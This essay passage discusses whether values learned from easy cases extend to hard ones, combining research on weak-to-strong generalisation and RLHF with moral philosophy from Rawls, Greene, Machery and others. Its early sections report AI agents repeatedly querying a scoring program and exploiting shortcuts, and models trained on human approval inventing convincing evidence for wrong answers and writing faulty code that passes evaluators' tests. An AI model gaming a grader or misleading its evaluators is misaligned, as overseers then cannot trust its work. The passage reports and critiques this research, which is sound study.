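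A recent paper by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, suggests that the problem is hard and that a high score can be misleading. The task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four established methods, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents given the same problem recovered 97% after 800 hours of combined work. When the researchers tried two of the agents' methods on new subjects, both worked on mathematics but one failed on computer code. A third trial, on a much larger commercial model, produced a gain too small to distinguish from chance, though the researchers suspect they had not drawn out enough of what that model knew.

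The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a scoring program as often as they liked and keep whatever raised the score, so the answer key shaped their methods without being in the training data. Some agents also found shortcuts, such as picking the most common answer to a mathematics problem because it was often right. An observer working on pensions has no such scoring program. Even in the chat experiment, the program held a record of which replies raters preferred, so a perfect score would show that a machine had learned what raters like, including anything they like by mistake.

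Whether the teacher's mistakes are random or systematic also matters. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, traces the main limits to the quality of the teacher and to the student training for so long that it starts to fit the teacher's errors. Suppose raters are wrong about a fifth of hard questions. If their errors are random, a capable model can average them out. But if the errors come from always preferring the more confident of two answers, the model can learn that preference, and more ratings will reinforce it. The evidence on framing and loss aversion suggests that people's mistakes about money and risk are often systematic.

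### Answers that look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested what happens when a model trains on an imperfect stand-in for human approval. Before and after training, the models answered questions about long passages and wrote programs to solve problems, and people judged the results. The 35 people who judged the reading answers had three minutes for each, and the ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes. All of them earned more for correct verdicts.

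| | Reading, reward model based on verdicts about similar answers | Reading, reward model based on general chat preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Verdicts that were wrong, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

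The models' answers were hardly more correct after training, but people approved them more often. In one set of results, the evaluators' judgments were less accurate than a coin toss. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that still passed the evaluators' simple tests.

Only these final evaluators had time limits. The first reward model learned from judgments people made without a time limit, and in the programming task the reward was for passing the two easiest tests. So the experiment shows that hurried evaluators became easier to fool, but not that training on hurried approval was the cause.

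The reading experiments also have a serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passages at all. Under these conditions, training could only teach a model to sound right. Chandna and colleagues repeated the version of the experiment that used general chat preferences, this time with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as reward rose.

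They did not rerun the human evaluations or retest the other two versions, and they accept that training on approval can reward models for misleading people. The original figures are still good evidence that people can become worse at spotting errors when a model changes how it argues, but poor evidence that ordinary training causes this. The corrected run suggests that the effect depends a lot on whether the judge has the information needed to check the answer.

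On easy questions, the correct answer and the answer that convinces a careful rater are nearly always the same, so these questions can't show which of the two a model has learned to give. Hase and colleagues' results give some reason for optimism, since their models were trained on easy questions and mostly did well on hard ones when graded against an answer key. A model that had learned only to give plausible answers would presumably have scored lower.

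### Marking an answer about values

Researchers could tell how well these models extended to hard questions only because they could mark the answers. If a machine learns from the woman's grocery choices and recommends pension plan Y, no answer key shows how much weight her husband's benefit should get. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the same obstacle in AI safety research, where experts must judge whether a new system is safe before they can see how it behaves with real power. When nobody can evaluate performance on the real task, researchers cannot directly measure how well training on an easier substitute carries over to it.

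They think researchers could either learn enough about how models generalise to predict the result, or improve human judgement of the hard task, for example by splitting it into easier parts. Splitting would help with a pension, because somebody can check what each plan will pay and for how long. But the woman would still have to judge how much of her own income to give up for her husband's security.

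The experiments may also have worked for a reason that doesn't apply to her. Ten school science questions aren't enough to teach college physics. Hase and colleagues think that their models had already learned the physics in earlier training, and that the easy examples only prompted them to use it. They also can't rule out that the training data included some of the test questions. A language model may likewise have been trained on text about what most couples want from a pension, but not on text about this woman.

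Hase and colleagues suggest that training on easy questions may lead a model to rely on an internal sense of which statements are true. That would explain why difficulty matters so little, since a fact about photosynthesis and a fact about quantum mechanics are true in the same way. There may be no similar link between how the woman shares cake and how she would share a pension.

Bowkis and colleagues recommend practising on problems whose answers are known but out of reach of the people or models involved, such as questions that are easy for a specialist and hard for everyone else. Researchers could try something similar with values by training a machine on a person's easy choices, having it predict a hard one, and comparing the prediction with what she decides after hearing the options explained and thinking for a few weeks. If the two agreed for many people, that would be better evidence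 for extending values from easy choices to hard ones than any result in mathematics or code. But the researchers would first have to assume that her considered choice is correct, which is itself a normative judgement about a hard case.

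## From ordinary moral judgements to strange cases

Moral philosophers have long had a similar problem. They test principles meant to settle difficult questions against judgements about particular cases, and those judgements can't be checked against known correct answers either. Several philosophers have proposed trusting some of these judgements, mostly ones about ordinary situations, more than others.

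### Considered judgements

The political philosopher John Rawls made an early proposal of this kind in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He looked for principles that would account for people's considered judgements, those they make under favourable conditions. The judge must not stand to gain or suffer from the verdict, must have looked carefully into the facts, and must feel sure of the answer. Rawls excluded judgements about hypothetical cases, and preferred cases that were not especially difficult and were likely to come up in ordinary life. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he also set aside judgements people make when upset or frightened.

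Rawls's conditions favour simple and familiar cases, but unlike the trusted-choice proposal, they allow high stakes as long as the person judging has little personal interest in the outcome. A murder trial can meet them because the juror has almost nothing at stake, even though the defendant has a great deal to lose. When an observer wants to know what a woman values for herself, the person judging necessarily has a stake, as she would in a decision about her own pension.

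Rawls also expected the principles that account for considered judgements to help with disputed cases. But he didn't treat those judgements as final. If a principle explains most of them but conflicts with one, a person may decide to give up that one. He later called the result of adjusting principles and judgements to each other "reflective equilibrium".

### Why familiar cases might deserve trust

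In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), the philosopher and neuroscientist Joshua Greene offers a psychological reason for trusting people more in familiar cases. He compares moral thinking to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are emotional reactions, such as a bystander's urge to jump into the water to save a drowning child. The manual mode is slow, conscious reasoning, through which the bystander might realise that he would drown too.

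Automatic reactions work well only if something has tuned them. Greene knows of three ways this can happen: through evolution, as with the fear of snakes; through culture, as when people who have never been shot at fear guns; and through personal trial and error, as when a child learns from touching a hot stove. Greene calls a problem unfamiliar when people have too little evolutionary, cultural and personal experience with it. Greene argues that it would be a "cognitive miracle" if our moral instincts were reliably good at such problems, so we should rely more on conscious reasoning for them.

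In brain scans by Greene and colleagues, people who judged a dilemma by rules and duties showed more activity in regions associated with emotion, while those who judged by overall consequences showed more in regions associated with reasoning. Greene concludes, more controversially, that we should lean towards judging by consequences when a moral problem is unfamiliar. He suspects that such problems include climate change, global terrorism and the trolley dilemmas. In one of these dilemmas, the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. The scans are relevant to how people reach a judgement, but they can't show that it is correct. Somebody who adds up consequences must still decide which consequences are good, and that may depend on the same emotional reactions.

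Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, objects that nobody can say precisely what "unfamiliar" means. Greene uses learning to drive as an example of an unfamiliar task, but most learners have ridden in cars for years, played with toy ones and heard warnings about traffic. If culture can teach people to fear guns, it can teach them something about driving. Yet almost every decision is also new in some respect. A doctor treating an ancient disease still faces a patient with a particular history and budget. Nearly any decision can therefore count as familiar or unfamiliar, depending on how strict the standard is.

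Dale concludes that philosophers should abandon the concept. This seems too strong, since many useful distinctions have no sharp boundary, and pushing someone off a footbridge to stop a trolley is clearly further from most people's experience than hitting a neighbour. But the objection matters to an observer who has to decide which situations belong in the trusted domain. Greene counts global poverty as unfamiliar but describes poverty itself as an age-old problem. A hungry child abroad might be the old problem at a greater distance, or a new problem with its own rules. People who disagree about how much they owe to strangers abroad are partly disagreeing about which of these it is.

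### Unusual thought experiments

Whereas Greene argues from how moral reactions develop, Édouard Machery argues from how people judge the imaginary cases that philosophers use to test theories. In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), he reviews experiments on these cases and looks for two signs of unreliability: people from different groups answer differently, or the same people answer differently when the presentation changes. For example, judgements about a well-known case concerning what a name refers to vary between cultures, and judgements about trolley cases depend on the order in which people read them.

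Machery thinks few of the cases researchers have tested are free of both problems. He admits that the effects are rarely very large, but several small ones can add up. He concludes that philosophers should suspend judgement about most such cases, unless they know that a particular case is an exception.

He does think people are fairly good at telling right from wrong in everyday life. He thinks philosophical cases cause trouble because they tend to be unusual, to mix irrelevant details with the point at issue, and to separate things that normally go together. The footbridge case has all these features. Attacking someone with bare hands nearly always does more harm than good, but here it would save a net four lives.

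Philosophers often build cases this way on purpose. According to a review of Machery's book in LSE Review of Books (2017), competing theories agree about everyday cases, so philosophers have to look at very different ones to choose between them, and those differences make the judgements unreliable. An observer who wants to learn how a woman weighs her own benefit against her husband's has the same problem when the observer trusts only her choices about shared groceries.

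Scientists also create artificial conditions to separate causes that occur together in nature, and this is not considered a weakness of physics. But scientists can check their conclusions in other ways. *The Reliability of Case Judgments* compares our everyday concepts to a child's first concept of a fish, which may wrongly include dolphins. Biologists corrected that mistake by examining dolphins, whereas a philosopher thinking about an imaginary case has only the concept he started with.

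Unusual cases aren't always hard to judge, though. Hardly anybody has seen a bright green horse, but anyone who saw one would know it was a horse.

Cases that separate things that usually go together can also be easy to judge. Hawke and Schoonen (2020), in *Are Gettier cases disturbing?*, discuss a man named Paul whose wife, Mary Jones, hasn't come home. A hospital tells him that it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash. That patient is a different Mary Jones, but his wife is in hospital a few miles away after a heart attack. Paul had good reason to believe that his wife was in hospital, and she was, but most people deny that he knew it. In a survey of more than 2,000 people in 23 countries, 70% to 90% of respondents in each country gave this answer.

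The hospital story separates knowledge from well-founded true belief, which usually go together, yet people still largely agree about it. Hawke and Schoonen think it is ordinary enough for everyday judgement to handle. In one study, 85% of people agreed on the hospital story, but only 63% gave the corresponding answer to a similar story about a man who reads the right time from a stopped clock. Hawke and Schoonen argue that the two stories differ in more than wording, so the gap doesn't show that irrelevant details swayed people.

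People can agree on a judgement and all be wrong. Hawke and Schoonen rely on the assumption, which Machery accepts, that ordinary judgements about knowledge are mostly right. Machery also accepts that his claim has exceptions. So the evidence supports distrusting only some judgements about strange cases. An observer has reason to distrust a judgement when it changes with the order of the questions or the irrelevant details of a story, and she can test for that directly.

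### Familiar judgements that were wrong

Trusting judgements about ordinary cases can mean trusting moral mistakes. Where slavery was common, people encountered it every day, and many saw nothing wrong with it. Rawls's conditions would exclude a slave owner's judgement, because he stands to gain from it, but they wouldn't clearly exclude that of a neighbour who owned no slaves, had thought about the matter calmly, and felt sure.

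Greene describes exploitation as an age-old problem, so his criterion doesn't obviously help either. But he argues only that automatic reactions can't work well unless experience has shaped them. This doesn't imply that experience always makes them work well, which the trusted-choice proposal has to assume because it treats familiar choices as evidence of what is right by the person's own values.

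Learning by trial and error also requires that people feel the effects of their own errors. A child who touches a hot stove burns her own hand. When a society mistreats a minority, most of the harm falls on people other than those responsible, who can repeat the mistake for generations without learning from it. This case also fails to meet the conditions that Kahneman and Klein set for trusting an expert's intuition, which are a regular environment and clear feedback.

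The philosopher Peter Railton argues that moral intuition is flexible and intelligent because it draws on a lifetime of experience. In reply, Greene (2017) agrees that intuitions can come from sophisticated learning, but argues that the learning needs representative examples and sound training. Thought experiments such as the footbridge case are not representative, since they reverse the usual link between an action and its results. Training is unsound in moral disputes between groups, since each group trains its members to share its own view.

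Rawls has a partial answer, because he allows a principle to overturn a trusted judgement. Someone who believes it is wrong to beat or sell people, but makes an exception for slaves, may find no principle that justifies the exception. This works only if some of their other judgements conflict with the prejudice. If the prejudice runs through everything they think, making their judgements fit together will preserve it.

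### Where moral theories part

Even sound judgements about ordinary cases might not settle strange ones. Scott Alexander (2018) observes in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* that people with strong arms tend to have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip. If the correlation between the two is 0.8, people whose arm strength is three standard deviations above average will have a grip about 2.4 standard deviations above average, on average, which is very good but probably not the best. For most purposes we can call people strong or weak, and the word "strong" becomes ambiguous only when we compare very strong people.

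Alexander thinks happiness works like this. Scandinavian countries rank happiest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotions, and African countries when they ask about meaning. A child learns the word from clear examples, such as a rich man with a loving family and a prisoner in constant pain, but she can't tell from these which of the three it refers to. Two people who settled on slightly different meanings could agree on 99.9% of questions and never notice the difference.

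He argues that people learn morality in the same way. Every familiar moral theory approves of giving to charity and condemns stealing from the poor, but the theories recommend completely different things when taken to extremes. His deliberately ridiculous examples include a utilitarian universe full of rats on heroin and a religious one in which everybody sings hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

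Alexander admits that the comparison with strength understates the problem. The person with the strongest arms still has a good grip, but a universe of drugged rats is an abomination from a religious point of view. Moral theories can also conflict within one person. Alexander describes his own morality as something like following all the theories at once, so when they disagree, every option horrifies him.

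He thinks this is a problem mainly for people who, like him, believe that morality depends on what we mean by it, because people who believe in moral facts independent of our opinions can simply try to act on those facts. But they still have to find out what the facts are, and they can't work out which theory is true if their only evidence is ordinary cases on which the theories agree.

### Human values under unfamiliar conditions

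Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised a related worry in 2018. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on, and people can design inputs that fool them. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of these problems. He suspects that people judge sensibly only in a small region of possible situations and more or less at random outside it. An AI system that was really trying to help could push people out of that region by giving them new powers faster than their moral thinking could adapt, or by finding arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

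One critic asked how a person's values could misfire if they are the standard of what is good for her. Dai replied that some values are more arbitrary than others. If a preference appears only because her mind extrapolated at random in a situation it couldn't handle, he sees little more reason to act on it than on one caused by a cosmic ray hitting her brain. Another researcher pointed out that people can reason explicitly, and that this has worked well in environments very different from those in which humans evolved. Dai partly agreed, but noted that reasoning can take a very long time to reach the right answer, and that cults and conspiracy theories already persuade many people.

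Armstrong suggested a rule for such situations in 2019. He starts from the idea that our concepts have a web of connotations. People who want "natural" food, for example, usually assume that it is also healthy, traditional and free of pollution. If a food is natural but lacks some of these other qualities, the preference for natural food no longer gives clear guidance, although the preferences for health and clean air still do. He would therefore give less weight to preferences about extreme situations, even if the person feels certain about them.

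*By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, also by Armstrong, adds a penalty for the situations themselves. His example is a race of beings created to enjoy slavery. Our objections to slavery normally assume that slaves want to be free, so they partly fail here. If such beings already exist, he sees no point in freeing them against their will, but he thinks we should avoid creating them. More generally, he would count a situation as bad when our usual reasons for a strong preference only partly apply to it, unless other considerations outweigh the penalty.

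A reader of the post suggested that the penalty follows from ordinary caution about estimates. Suppose a machine compares a familiar future, which it correctly values at 10, with 100 strange futures that are all worth 0. Its estimates for the strange futures have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5. There is about a 90% chance that at least one of them will look better than the familiar future. If the machine subtracts 5 from every strange future, the chance falls to about 13%. Overrating a bad option can be disastrous because the machine then picks it, while underrating a good one only means missing an opportunity.

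### Ignoring a preference or noticing that there isn't one

Armstrong accepts that his penalty overrides the person to some extent. Whether this is a loss depends on whether she had a preference to override. In a discussion of Alexander's essay, one commenter imagined rerunning somebody's life up to the moment she answers a strange question. If her answer varied between runs because of her mood or some other trivial detail, it would be odd to say that she really had an opinion, and ignoring her answer would lose very little.

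An observer can't rerun someone's life, but can test whether their answer is stable by rewording the question or asking again on another day. People's answers about Paul's wife would probably be more stable than their answers about trolleys. If a woman firmly opposes becoming a contented slave, however the question is put, then giving her answer less weight just because the situation is extreme discards information. A stable answer may still be a prejudice, which is a reason to examine its grounds, but the strangeness of the case doesn't by itself show that it is one.

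The penalty also favours the status quo. Armstrong gives the example of gender, whose connotations go together less than they used to. He thinks people may be content with this change once they have reflected on it, though the penalty would initially count against it. A person's wish to develop her values through reflection can outweigh the penalty, but without that wish, the penalty might preserve whatever arrangement she grew up with. Armstrong defends this bias towards the present as prudent while we are still working out what people value.

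### Extend, abstain or reason afresh

Suppose a drug could remove grief with no other effect that doctors can detect, and a machine must advise a widow on whether to take it. She has always taken painkillers for headaches and kept photographs of her dead parents where she can see them.

One policy is to extend her ordinary values to this case. Her choices about painkillers suggest that she would take the drug, but her choices about photographs suggest that she would refuse it. Until now she could both avoid pointless pain and stay attached to people she had lost, so she never had to rank the two. As with the pensions, extending her values is safer when every plausible interpretation of her ordinary choices supports the same decision, as it would if the drug also caused blindness.

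Another policy is to abstain, as Machery recommends for thought experiments. A philosopher can leave a question open indefinitely with little harm. Benjamin Plaut proposes a practical version in a research agenda on AI safety. He argues that AI systems will inevitably face unfamiliar conditions and that nobody can specify in advance a reward function that is correct for all of them. He concludes that a system should respond to unfamiliarity by acting cautiously, for example by asking for help. This suits the grief drug, because the woman can always take it later. It doesn't suit a family that must decide today whether to keep an unconscious relative on a ventilator, because waiting means deciding to continue for now.

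Abstaining also means missing out on a benefit when the strange option is good. Surgery without agony was new when surgeons began using ether in the 1840s, so a rule against strange situations would have counted against anaesthesia, although patients' dislike of pain would easily have outweighed that objection. A commenter on Alexander's essay proposed a less restrictive kind of caution, in which the observer scales the competing theories so that they roughly agree about ordinary life, then picks the option with the best worst case across them. If ordinary life is one of the options, the choice will be about as good as ordinary life, or better, according to every theory.

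Greene's policy is to reason afresh. The woman might ask what grief does for her and learn that people who take the drug also become less affectionate towards the living. She could then refuse it because of something she has always cared about, and her ordinary choices would be a good guide once she knew the facts. If the drug affects only grief, reasoning can clarify the conflict, but it can't calculate how much pain her attachment is worth from her past choices, because she never had to trade one against the other. After some weeks she may decide that she would rather grieve. The machine could not have predicted this from her photographs, and it could reasonably ask her again in a few months, in different words, before treating her answer as settled.
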